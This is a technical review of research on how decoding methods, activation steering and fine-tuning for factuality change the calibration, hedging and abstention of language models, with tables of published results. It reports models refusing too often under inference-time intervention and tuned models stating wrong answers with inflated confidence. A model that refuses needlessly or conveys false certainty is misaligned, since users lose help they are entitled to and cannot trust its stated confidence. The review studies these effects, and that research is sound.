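DoLa made all three models look much more certain, and their confidence became a slightly less reliable guide to which answers were good. For the Llama models, accuracy seems unlikely to have risen enough to justify the added certainty, since Da Silva and colleagues found almost no benefit from DoLa on Llama 2 and Llama 3, although they used different tests and model versions.

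Contrastive decoding did more damage in one case, cutting the ranking score of Llama 2 7B Chat on trivia from 63.0 to 16.0. But the effect depends heavily on the task. On translation, judged by overlap with a reference text, it raised the same model's score from 38.7 to 49.3.

These experiments measured the probabilities after the decoding method altered them. A developer could instead let DoLa choose the words and take token confidence from the unmodified final layer. This would avoid DoLa's inflated numbers, but the confidence would sometimes be for a word that the final layer ranked second or third.

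No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured accuracy, ECE and hedging together before and after applying a decoding method, although researchers continue to develop new versions. Induce-then-contrast decoding trains or prompts a second model to hallucinate and subtracts its predictions from the original model's, and *DHI* (2026) builds such a second model from purely factual data. Decoding methods also seem to do little about errors that a model makes with high token confidence. In tests by Huang and colleagues, DoLa and four other defences removed at most about 8% of these errors.

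### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Their method, ITI, acts on attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They first gave LLaMA-7B thousands of true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and recorded the activations of every head. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false. The best classifier was right 83.3% of the time, while many were no better than chance.

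They then kept the 48 heads with the best classifiers. For each, they computed the average activation for true answers and for false answers, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, ITI pushes each chosen head in this direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $h$ is the head's activation, $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 15.

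ITI pushes the model's activations in the same way for every question, whether or not the model knows the answer. So it can make a model more cautious or more forthcoming overall, but the push contains no information about which answers are doubtful. Any such information has to come from the model's own processing.

ITI raised the truthfulness score of LLaMA-7B from 31.6% to 49.1%, and that of Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, from 55.6% to 88.6%. Some of the gain came from less informative replies. Vicuna's score for answers that are both truthful and informative rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, so the gap between the two scores widened from about 4 points to nearly 15.

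Raising ITI's strength made the trade-off worse. Truthfulness and "I have no comment" replies both increased, while the combined score rose and then fell. Li and colleagues advise users who are very worried about falsehoods to turn the strength up. On these models, ITI mostly erred towards refusing too often, which is the opposite of the overconfidence this report examines.

ITI doesn't always have this effect, though. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) repeated the test on newer models, with the same prompt and human-written training answers. On Llama 3 8B, ITI cut refusals from 18.6% of questions to 6.6%, and truthfulness fell from 58.6% to 34.6%. Under the same assumptions as before, false answers rose from 41% to 65%, and attempt accuracy fell from 49% to 30%. ITI also reduced truthfulness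 on Llama 2 7B but improved it on Llama 2 13B. Developers therefore can't assume that steering a model along a direction labelled "truthful" will make it more careful, or even more accurate.

ITI's effect on calibration is just as inconsistent. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, compared ITI with ordinary prompting on multiple-choice tests. On RACE, a reading test, Mistral 7B was right 61% of the time either way, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with ITI. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, its ECE improved from 0.33 to 0.12 while accuracy dropped from 81% to 74%. The RACE result may not mean overconfidence, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.197 to 0.178.

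### Steering a model between answering and abstaining

Researchers have also steered confidence itself, which gives more direct evidence about why abstention changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes such an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. They warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

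To find a direction for confidence, they took 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the two groups' average activations shouldn't merely reflect whether an answer was right. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions.

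| Per 100 questions | Pushed towards low confidence | Pushed towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Right answers | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Attempt accuracy | 59.2% | 53.7% |

(The numbers of right and wrong answers follow from the reported coverage and attempt accuracy.)

Wrong answers more than tripled, but attempt accuracy dropped by only 5.5 points, so that measure alone misses most of the change. Each reply was a single digit, so the model could not hedge any of these errors. It was right on about half of the extra questions it answered, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing, which means its earlier abstentions had held back some useful knowledge as well as mistakes.

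The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. However, the experiment doesn't clearly separate confidence from an inclination to answer. The model always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option, abstaining, had the highest probability. The paper measures the confidence shift as the change in the gap between the best answer and that fifth option, which is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering direction also came from this gap. The experiment does show that a small change to the model's activations can turn refusals into answers.

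Familiarity may be the normal trigger for that inclination. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that declines questions by default, and found that internal features which respond to familiar names switch the refusal off. A model with such a circuit will make up an answer if it recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. A factuality intervention that strengthens the model's recall of a name could therefore also suppress the refusal without supplying the missing fact.

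Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested a related idea on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether their subject was real. One pair was about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. They took the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction for abstention. Adding it in the middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented things, but also more about real ones. Subtracting it made the model answer questions about invented things. Random directions had no effect.

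The procedure was repeated with ambiguous questions and with harmful requests. Steering along the direction found for one kind of prompt also changed how often the model abstained on the others, and the three directions partly overlapped. So an intervention meant to stop a model from needlessly refusing harmless requests could also make it less likely to admit that it doesn't know something.

Steering can also teach a model to hold back. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) trains the shift into the model's weights, so that the model learns to answer questions within its knowledge and decline those outside it. The effect depends on the question, whereas ITI applies the same shift to every question.

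Retrieval can make models more likely to answer, even without activation steering. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) found that adding retrieved documents could make models abstain less even when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A page about the right topic may have much the same effect as a familiar name. An evaluation of retrieval therefore needs questions for which the search fails, because gains from successful searches can hide these errors in an average over all questions.

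### Methods that aim at accuracy and calibration together

These results don't show that a trade-off is inevitable. Liu and colleagues built a method that estimates confidence and then uses it to choose words. Its first part, ActCab, is a single linear layer that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's last-layer activations. To avoid training it only on labels of one or zero, they grouped the training answers by predicted confidence and used each group's actual accuracy as the target. On Llama 2 7B, this gave an average ECE of 0.054 over five question sets, compared with 0.118 for token confidence.

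The second part, CoDec, considers the seven most probable next tokens. It scores each one by combining the model's probability (weight 0.3) with ActCab's confidence (weight 0.7). It keeps the finished answer only if ActCab assigns it higher confidence than the answer from ordinary decoding.

In the TruthfulQA test where ITI had failed on Llama 3 8B, CoDec raised refusals from 18.6% to 28.9% of questions, but it also raised right answers from about 40% to 55% and cut false answers from 41% to 16%. This is much better than reducing false answers through refusals alone. Both Llama 2 models showed the same pattern.

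The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On TriviaQA, CoDec changed accuracy by no more than about one point on any of the three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that CoDec can bring out knowledge a model already has but can't add knowledge it lacks. TruthfulQA may also suit the method unusually well, since its questions often contain a false premise and a classifier could learn to favour replies that deny that premise.

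The reported calibration results for ActCab are for ordinary sampled answers, not the answers that CoDec selects. Calibration could differ between the two, because searching for answers with high confidence scores tends to turn up some whose scores are too high. Anyone who shows this score to users should therefore recheck its calibration on the selected answers.

CORAL, the method that Miao and colleagues propose, adjusts the probabilities of multiple-choice options. A small network reads the model's activations for each option and predicts how far its probability is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the model gives 0.2 to the right option and 0.7 to a wrong one, the ideal corrections are +0.8 and −0.7. CORAL adds the predicted corrections, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Because the network learns by minimising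 squared error, it is in effect trained on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so accuracy and calibration should be able to improve together. The results for Mistral 7B fit this:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CORAL | ECE, ordinary | ECE, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.3% | 64.2% | 0.185 | 0.033 |
| RACE (reading) | 61.4% | 74.9% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 61.9% | 73.5% | 0.086 | 0.037 |
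| HellaSwag (continuations) | 81.2% | 82.4% | 0.329 | 0.031 |

The networks had trained on other questions from the first two tests but on none from ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag, so it is less likely that they merely learned the quirks of one question set. But CORAL needs 8,000 to 10,000 questions with known answers for training, and a set of options to choose from. It corrects numbers attached to those options, so these results don't show whether a model would word a written answer more honestly.

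Some newer methods steer models towards greater certainty. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduce one such method, USteer, in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. It uses a score that estimates how likely the model's output is to be right, calculates how each layer's activations affect that score, and nudges them in the direction that raises it. They report fewer hallucinations across several reasoning tasks. However, the score was originally used to detect bad answers, and steering could also raise it for answers that stay wrong. Comparing the score's AUROC before and after steering would show whether it still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

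## Experiments on fine-tuning for factuality

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last without special decoding or steering. What the model learns depends on which answers the training favours. A score that counts only right and wrong claims does not reward the model for keeping its hedges.

### Training on pairs of answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models on pairs of their own answers, without human labels. The procedure has five steps:

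1. The model writes several answers to each prompt: ten for a biography, six for a medical question.
2. A second model, GPT-3.5, splits each answer into short factual claims.
3. A scoring method rates every claim, and the answer gets the average.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal, and the higher-scoring answer counts as the better one. Ten answers make up to 45 pairs.
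5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs.

For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model it started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

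Tian and colleagues scored responses for factuality in two ways. In the first, a checker model compares each claim with Wikipedia, and the response's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The second needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the base model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 70% of the samples say 1955 and 30% say 1953, the score is 0.7, whichever year the response gave. A variant sums the squares of the shares instead.

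Suppose a draft biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma makes three correct claims but gives his birth year as 1953 instead of 1955. The model could improve the draft in four ways. The last column uses an assumed confidence of 0.9 for each of the three correct claims.

| Change | New wording | Wikipedia score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "He was born in 1953." | 75% | 0.85 |
| Correct the claim | "He was born in 1955." | 100% | 0.85 |
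| Drop the claim | (nothing) | 100% | 0.90 |
| Make it vaguer | "He was born in the 1950s." | 100% | 0.925 |
| Hedge it | "He was possibly born in 1953." | 75% | 0.85 |

The Wikipedia score rewards the first three changes equally. The confidence score rewards vagueness most and doesn't reward the correction at all. Neither score reliably rewards the hedge. The 75% in the last row assumes that GPT-3.5 leaves out "possibly" when it lists the claims. If GPT-3.5 keeps the word, the checker has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a possibility, and it could mark the claim as either supported or unsupported.

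Tian and colleagues open their paper with an example of a hedged answer. They point out that a model that says "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born is nearly always correct, yet ordinary text prediction penalises it heavily. But their own scores would reward only "Paris" and give no credit for "probably".

They applied the method to two Meta models from 2023. The table shows the average number of claims per biography. "Before" is the model after supervised fine-tuning on the sampled answers.

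| Model and score used in training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, before | 13.5 | 6.5 | 70% |
| Llama 1 7B, Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81% |
| Llama 1 7B, confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 13.5 | 6.5 | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B, confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78% |

Both scores brought Llama 1 to about the same share of right claims. With the Wikipedia score it made slightly more right claims and far fewer wrong ones, but with the confidence score it lost nearly as many right claims as wrong ones, so much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. On the medical questions, the confidence score instead raised the number of right claims, from 10.0 to 11.5 for Llama 1.

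Nobody counted hedges in this experiment, but fine-tuning with the Wikipedia score reduced Llama 2's errors from 6.5 to 2.8 per biography. Even if the fine-tuned model hedged none of its errors, the number of unhedged errors could have risen only if the earlier model had hedged more than half of its own. That is unlikely, since Llama 2 rarely hedges in paragraphs like these unless researchers train or prompt it to. So, at least for these biographies, the result is evidence against the worry that factuality training leaves more unhedged errors.

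### Rewarding right answers or calibrated readers

Band and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning, one for factuality and one to help readers make calibrated forecasts. Both models wrote paragraphs on topics taken from TriviaQA questions.

A reader sees the model's paragraph and a related question, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reader is instructed to ignore prior knowledge of the answer. The model counts as calibrated if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. This definition works for long texts, where a single confidence score for the whole paragraph would mean little.

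The factuality model first learned from paragraphs that Llama 2 had written with eight fact-checked examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for paragraphs that gave the right answer to the question.

For the calibrated model, the researchers had Llama 2 write eight paragraphs on each topic. Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, merged them into one and added a level of confidence to each claim according to how many of the eight agreed. Llama 2 learned to write such summaries directly. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

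$$R = \log f(y),$$

where $f(y)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the right answer $y$. Using people or a large model as readers during training would have been slow, so two smaller models did the job. One listed the answers mentioned in the paragraph and the other gave each a probability. An extra penalty kept these probabilities close to a total of 1.

The log score is a proper scoring rule that severely penalises false certainty, whereas a reward for right answers alone would not penalise it. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A paragraph that conveys these odds scores $0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.67$ on average. A paragraph that leaves the reader certain of A scores 0 if A is right and $\ln 0.0001 \approx -9.2$ if B is right, because the researchers set a floor of 0.0001 on the probability. Its average is about −3.7.

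In the table, Claude 2 plays the reader except in the second row. The last row scores every claim in a biography separately.

| Test | Accuracy, factuality model | Accuracy, calibrated model | ECE, factuality model | ECE, calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy (quiz show) | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.088 |
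| SciQ (school science) | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The calibrated model matched or slightly beat the factuality model's accuracy on every set of questions and had a much lower ECE, so honest wording didn't make this model less accurate. It may not have reduced accuracy at the first stage either, before training used the log score. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the model trained only on summaries had already fallen to 0.166, and that model was right 61.0% of the time, against 61.2% for the factuality model at the same stage.

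The factuality model didn't state its confidence, so the researchers fixed the simulated reader's confidence at 100%, which makes ECE equal to the error rate. The human results suggest that this was fair. Human readers gave their own probabilities, and their ECE of 0.404 also equals the error rate, as it would if they took every answer as certain.

The factuality model also started from a model that didn't hedge, so there were no hedges for training to remove. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 61.2% to 63.3%, so its unhedged errors fell from about 39 to 37 per hundred questions. The experiment shows that rewarding right answers doesn't teach a model to hedge. Band and colleagues didn't test whether this reward removes existing hedges, which would require applying it to a model that already hedges, such as the calibrated model after its first stage.

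### Human readers and new domains

The human readers were unusually careful. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test, and the 15 who did best on a second, hour-long test did the main task. The researchers later removed five whose judgements had begun to disagree with Claude 2's. The remaining readers judged paragraphs about 1,008 questions and were told to take the wording literally. The experiment shows that attentive people can recover the intended confidence, but removing the five readers makes human agreement with the simulated reader look somewhat better than it was.

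The model was trained only on TriviaQA topics, and its calibration was worse on specialist questions. Its ECE rose from 0.108 on TriviaQA to 0.342 on biomedicine, where it answered 38.9% of questions correctly. If all of that gap is overconfidence, readers were about 73% sure of the biomedical answers on average. That is far better than a model that always sounds certain, but the percentages would still badly mislead a doctor who relied on them.

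One quiz question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented a muffler for cars, invented for guns. The answer is a silencer. The factuality model answered, without hedging, that he invented the Maxim machine gun, which his father invented. The calibrated model gave the Maxim gun a 50% chance, the silencer 25% and "the machine gun" 25%. Its most likely answer was also wrong, but a reader would know to check it and would see the right one among the alternatives.

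Both models also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task that neither had trained on. One subject was Rory Byrne, a South African designer of Formula One cars. The factuality model described him as British and gave six career dates, including that he worked for Williams from 1981 to 1994, when he was actually at Toleman and Benetton. The calibrated model also described him as British, but began with "I believe". It gave no dates, and it put the chance that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren at 75%, and the chance that he had designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus at 50%.

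The calibrated version is more honest overall, but not reliably. It expressed 90% confidence that Byrne had won several design awards, including a "Loeb Award", although the well-known award of that name is for business journalism. The only claim it described as "certain" was that he had had a profound impact on Formula One, which is hard to get wrong.

Vagueness like this explains part of the 6.9-point gain in accuracy on the biographies. Band and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy of their hedging models to a larger share of imprecise claims that are still correct. But vagueness can't explain most of the improvement in calibration. A model that stated everything as certain and was right 46.8% of the time would have an ECE of 0.532, and the calibrated model's ECE was half that.

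### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

The choice of training examples can also improve or reduce factuality. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, argue that detailed, expert-written answers can teach a model to make claims beyond its knowledge. The answers are accurate, but a model that has never learned the facts in them may start to supply such details anyway.

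The researchers estimated how unsure a model was of every claim in its training answers and marked the most uncertain quarter as unfamiliar. Their first method, UNIT-cut, removes these claims, and a language model rewrites what is left. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with UNIT-cut on a full set of expert answers. GPT-4o judged informativeness by comparing each answer with one from a baseline model, and was told to ignore whether the answers were true. The informativeness score is the share of comparisons the fine-tuned model won plus half the share it tied.

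| Model and topics | Truthful claims, ordinary | Truthful claims, UNIT-cut | Informativeness, ordinary | Informativeness, UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, topics not in Wikipedia | 73.8% | 88.9% | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, topics not in Wikipedia | 80.6% | 83.1% | 39.9 | 45.2 |

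Llama became much more truthful and clearly less informative. The trade-off isn't universal, since Qwen improved on both measures for topics outside Wikipedia.

The second method, UNIT-ref, keeps the training answers whole and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. The main answers stayed about as truthful and informative as after ordinary fine-tuning, so any benefit has to come from the list. Wu and colleagues scored the list by averaging the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left off. Listing claims at random would score 50%, and the models scored between 48.7% and 55.4%. A model would score 55% if, for example, it listed 30% of its false claims and 20% of its true ones, which would leave most of its errors unlisted.

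The lists matched the models' own uncertainty better, with scores of 57 to 72% on the same kind of measure. Being unsure of a claim is a weak sign that it is false. Even with the best possible cut-off, the uncertainty estimate seldom scored above 65% at spotting errors. This is worrying because, when a training answer has no unfamiliar claims, UNIT-ref adds a sentence saying that the model is "confident about the accuracy" of what it wrote. A model could easily learn to attach that assurance to false answers.

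Removing unfamiliar facts may also make a model overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning on facts a model already knows makes it overconfident, while new facts improve its calibration. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability of the training answer towards 1. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 70%, further training on it raises the model's confidence without making the answer more correct.

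Fine-tuning with UNIT-cut could therefore reduce false claims but inflate the model's confidence in every claim it still makes. Wu and colleagues didn't measure calibration after fine-tuning, so this is a guess. The problem seems fixable. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, treats known and new facts differently during training. On Llama 3 8B, it cut ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning, without reducing performance.

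### Methods from 2026 that train on uncertainty

Several newer methods build a model's uncertainty into different parts of factuality training. Their main tests mostly don't measure whether the model's answers convey that uncertainty to the reader.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the model's state of knowledge in words and add this description to the question. They sample six answers to each training question. They say the model "has knowledge" if at least one answer is right, and is "honest" if all six have the same meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times therefore lacks knowledge but counts as honest, although a user would find this kind of error hardest to notice.

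During reinforcement learning, FAITH gives one point for a right answer and adds between −2 and +2 points for the model's state of knowledge. As the formula stands, the second part depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to every possible reply and can't make an honest reply score better than a bluff. The model can still use the description of its state of knowledge in the prompt. A separate model then revises the answer with passages from Wikipedia.

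Dong and colleagues report two measures. Precision is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and refuses. Llama 3 8B reached 74.3% precision and 45.7% truthfulness on the kinds of questions it was trained on. Unlike plain accuracy, truthfulness gives credit for justified refusals, but neither precision nor truthfulness takes hedges into account.

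PRISM acts on token confidence instead. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, start from training answers with a risk score for each sentence, which is high when its facts have little support. A sentence that relies on a risky earlier sentence inherits its risk. Where the model is very sure of a word in a risky claim, an extra term in the training loss lowers that word's probability:

$$-\log(1 - p).$$

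This term applies only if the word is the model's first choice and would remain so after a planned reduction in its probability. For example, if the word has a probability of 0.8, the next most likely word has 0.1, and the reduction set by the claim's risk score is a quarter, the first would drop to 0.6 and the second would rise to 0.2. The first word would still be the model's first choice, so the term applies. The aim is for the model to choose the same word with less confidence.

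Xu and colleagues report better factuality scores than ordinary fine-tuning on several models, and find that the extra term works best with a small weight. Their factuality tests measure whether a reply agrees with a reference text and how often the model answers trivia questions correctly when given retrieved passages. These tests don't measure hedging, and lower token confidence wouldn't by itself make the model write words like "possibly".

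Calibration-aware generation makes the model judge its own reasoning before it answers. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) took reasoning from existing models, checked each step against web searches and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers to remove or tone down anything that rested on unreliable steps. The fine-tuned model learned to produce the labels and the cautious answer in one go.

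Their main score combines the share of claims that are correct with the number of correct claims, capped at a target for each type of question. It therefore penalises a model that improves only by saying very little, unlike the scores in Tian and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3 14B's average score over five tests rose from 67.5 to 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 61.5 to 71.8. Training the same models to abstain lowered their scores to 44.2 and 24.2.

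The labels affect what the model writes. Switching labels from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. In normal use, the method shortened the final answers of three Qwen3 models by 56 to 63%, so the gain seems to come largely from leaving out doubtful claims.

Luo and colleagues tested calibration and found that the labels separated sound reasoning steps from faulty ones better than the original model did when asked to judge them. But they tested only the reasoning, not the wording of the answer. Someone who reads only the answer never sees the labels, and may be unable to distinguish a claim that barely passed from one in which the model had high confidence. Counting the hedged and unhedged errors that remain in the shorter answers would show whether readers are better off.

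## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Comparing an assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of all its post-training. To measure the effect of each stage separately, researchers need the versions of the model between stages, which few developers publish.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the source of the graphs that Kalai and Vempala reprinted. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with how often that answer was right. The two nearly matched for the base model, but post-training made the calibration clearly worse. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The base model had only slightly beaten GPT-3.5 on that test.

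OpenAI didn't say which part of post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. The multiple-choice test also doesn't show that GPT-4 stopped hedging, since each reply was a single letter. OpenAI even warned that training on human feedback can make a model hedge too much.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar pattern in written answers. They measured confidence by how consistently a model gave answers with the same meaning, and tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not reliably well calibrated. In one Mistral 7B family, the version trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better.

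One proposed explanation is that text prediction penalises miscalibration. If a model assigns its top answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time, it can reduce its loss by moving some of that probability to other answers. To do this, it must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach a given answer. That is hard when a long chain of reasoning comes before the answer, and base models did lose their calibration when they reasoned step by step.

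### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a test about people, places and works of varying fame. They counted the wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 95%. The fourth column below is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers above that threshold.

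| Model (base → tuned) | Accuracy | Wrong answers at 95% confidence or more | Error rate among all answers at 95% or more | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
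| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident correct answers also increased, by a factor of 2 to 4, so the error rate in the fourth column is a fairer measure of the harm. Someone who trusted every answer above the threshold would have been wrong about 3% of the time with a base model and 11 to 26% of the time with a tuned one. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

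About 68% of the errors also persisted when the researchers sampled more answers to the same question, so checking for consistency would miss most of them. Disagreement in meaning between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51, barely better than chance, for tuned ones. Token confidence was more informative for tuned models. Even among answers above the 95% threshold, its AUROC was 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B.

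However, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, so this training was not a successful factuality intervention. The drop also accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If Mistral Nemo's calibration error after training is all overconfidence, its average confidence rose from about 58% to 74% while its accuracy fell by 10 points, so the loss of accuracy explains about two fifths of its increase in ECE.

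The paper's accuracy results also contradict each other. In an appendix breakdown, Mistral 7B improves from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The same breakdown lists 92 confident errors for Qwen3 8B before and 924 after, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. In both sets of results, confident errors increase at least tenfold for every model, so I trust the direction but not the exact size.

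The models in the study were told to reply with only the name of the answer, so the study didn't measure whether they would express uncertainty in words, such as "I think". A model that assigns 97% probability to a false name under this instruction might still hedge in an ordinary conversation.

### How much comes from the prompt

Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. To check whether the template caused the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the questions without it. The table shows the number of confident errors.

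| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

According to the paper's introduction, tuned models without the template still made 4.1 to 6.0 times as many confident errors as base models. That range excludes Mistral 7B, which made 13.7 times as many according to the table. The introduction also attributes the "vast majority" of the increase to the changed weights, but for two of the three models, removing the template eliminated most of it.

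The comparison is also confounded, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare question lacked. Still, the tuned models made more confident errors than the base models under both prompts, so the template can't be the whole cause of the difference.

### Which stage of training does it

Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, with a published version from each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as those to maths problems. Huang and colleagues ran all four 8B versions on the same questions.

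| Version | Confident errors | Error rate among confident answers | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning roughly quadrupled the number of confident errors, the largest proportional increase, although DPO added more of them in absolute terms. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so their length can't explain the trend.

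The same test on Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO, while its average answer grew from 3 tokens to more than 29. In a full sentence, words that could easily have been different lower the average probability, whether or not the model is sure of the fact. With the threshold lowered to 80%, supervised fine-tuning slightly increased confident errors, from 1,341 to 1,473.

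These results show that ordinary assistant training can inflate token confidence. None of the training stages aimed only at factuality, so we can't tell from them what a factuality reward would add.

### Why preference optimisation keeps widening the margin

The DPO loss from the section on fine-tuning has the form $-\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is the difference inside the brackets of that formula, and it measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. The slope of the loss is

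$$\frac{d}{dm}\log(1+e^{-m}) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is negative for every finite $m$, so a wider margin always reduces the loss. The slope flattens as the margin grows, from −0.5 at $m=0$ to −0.27 at $m=1$ and −0.02 at $m=4$.

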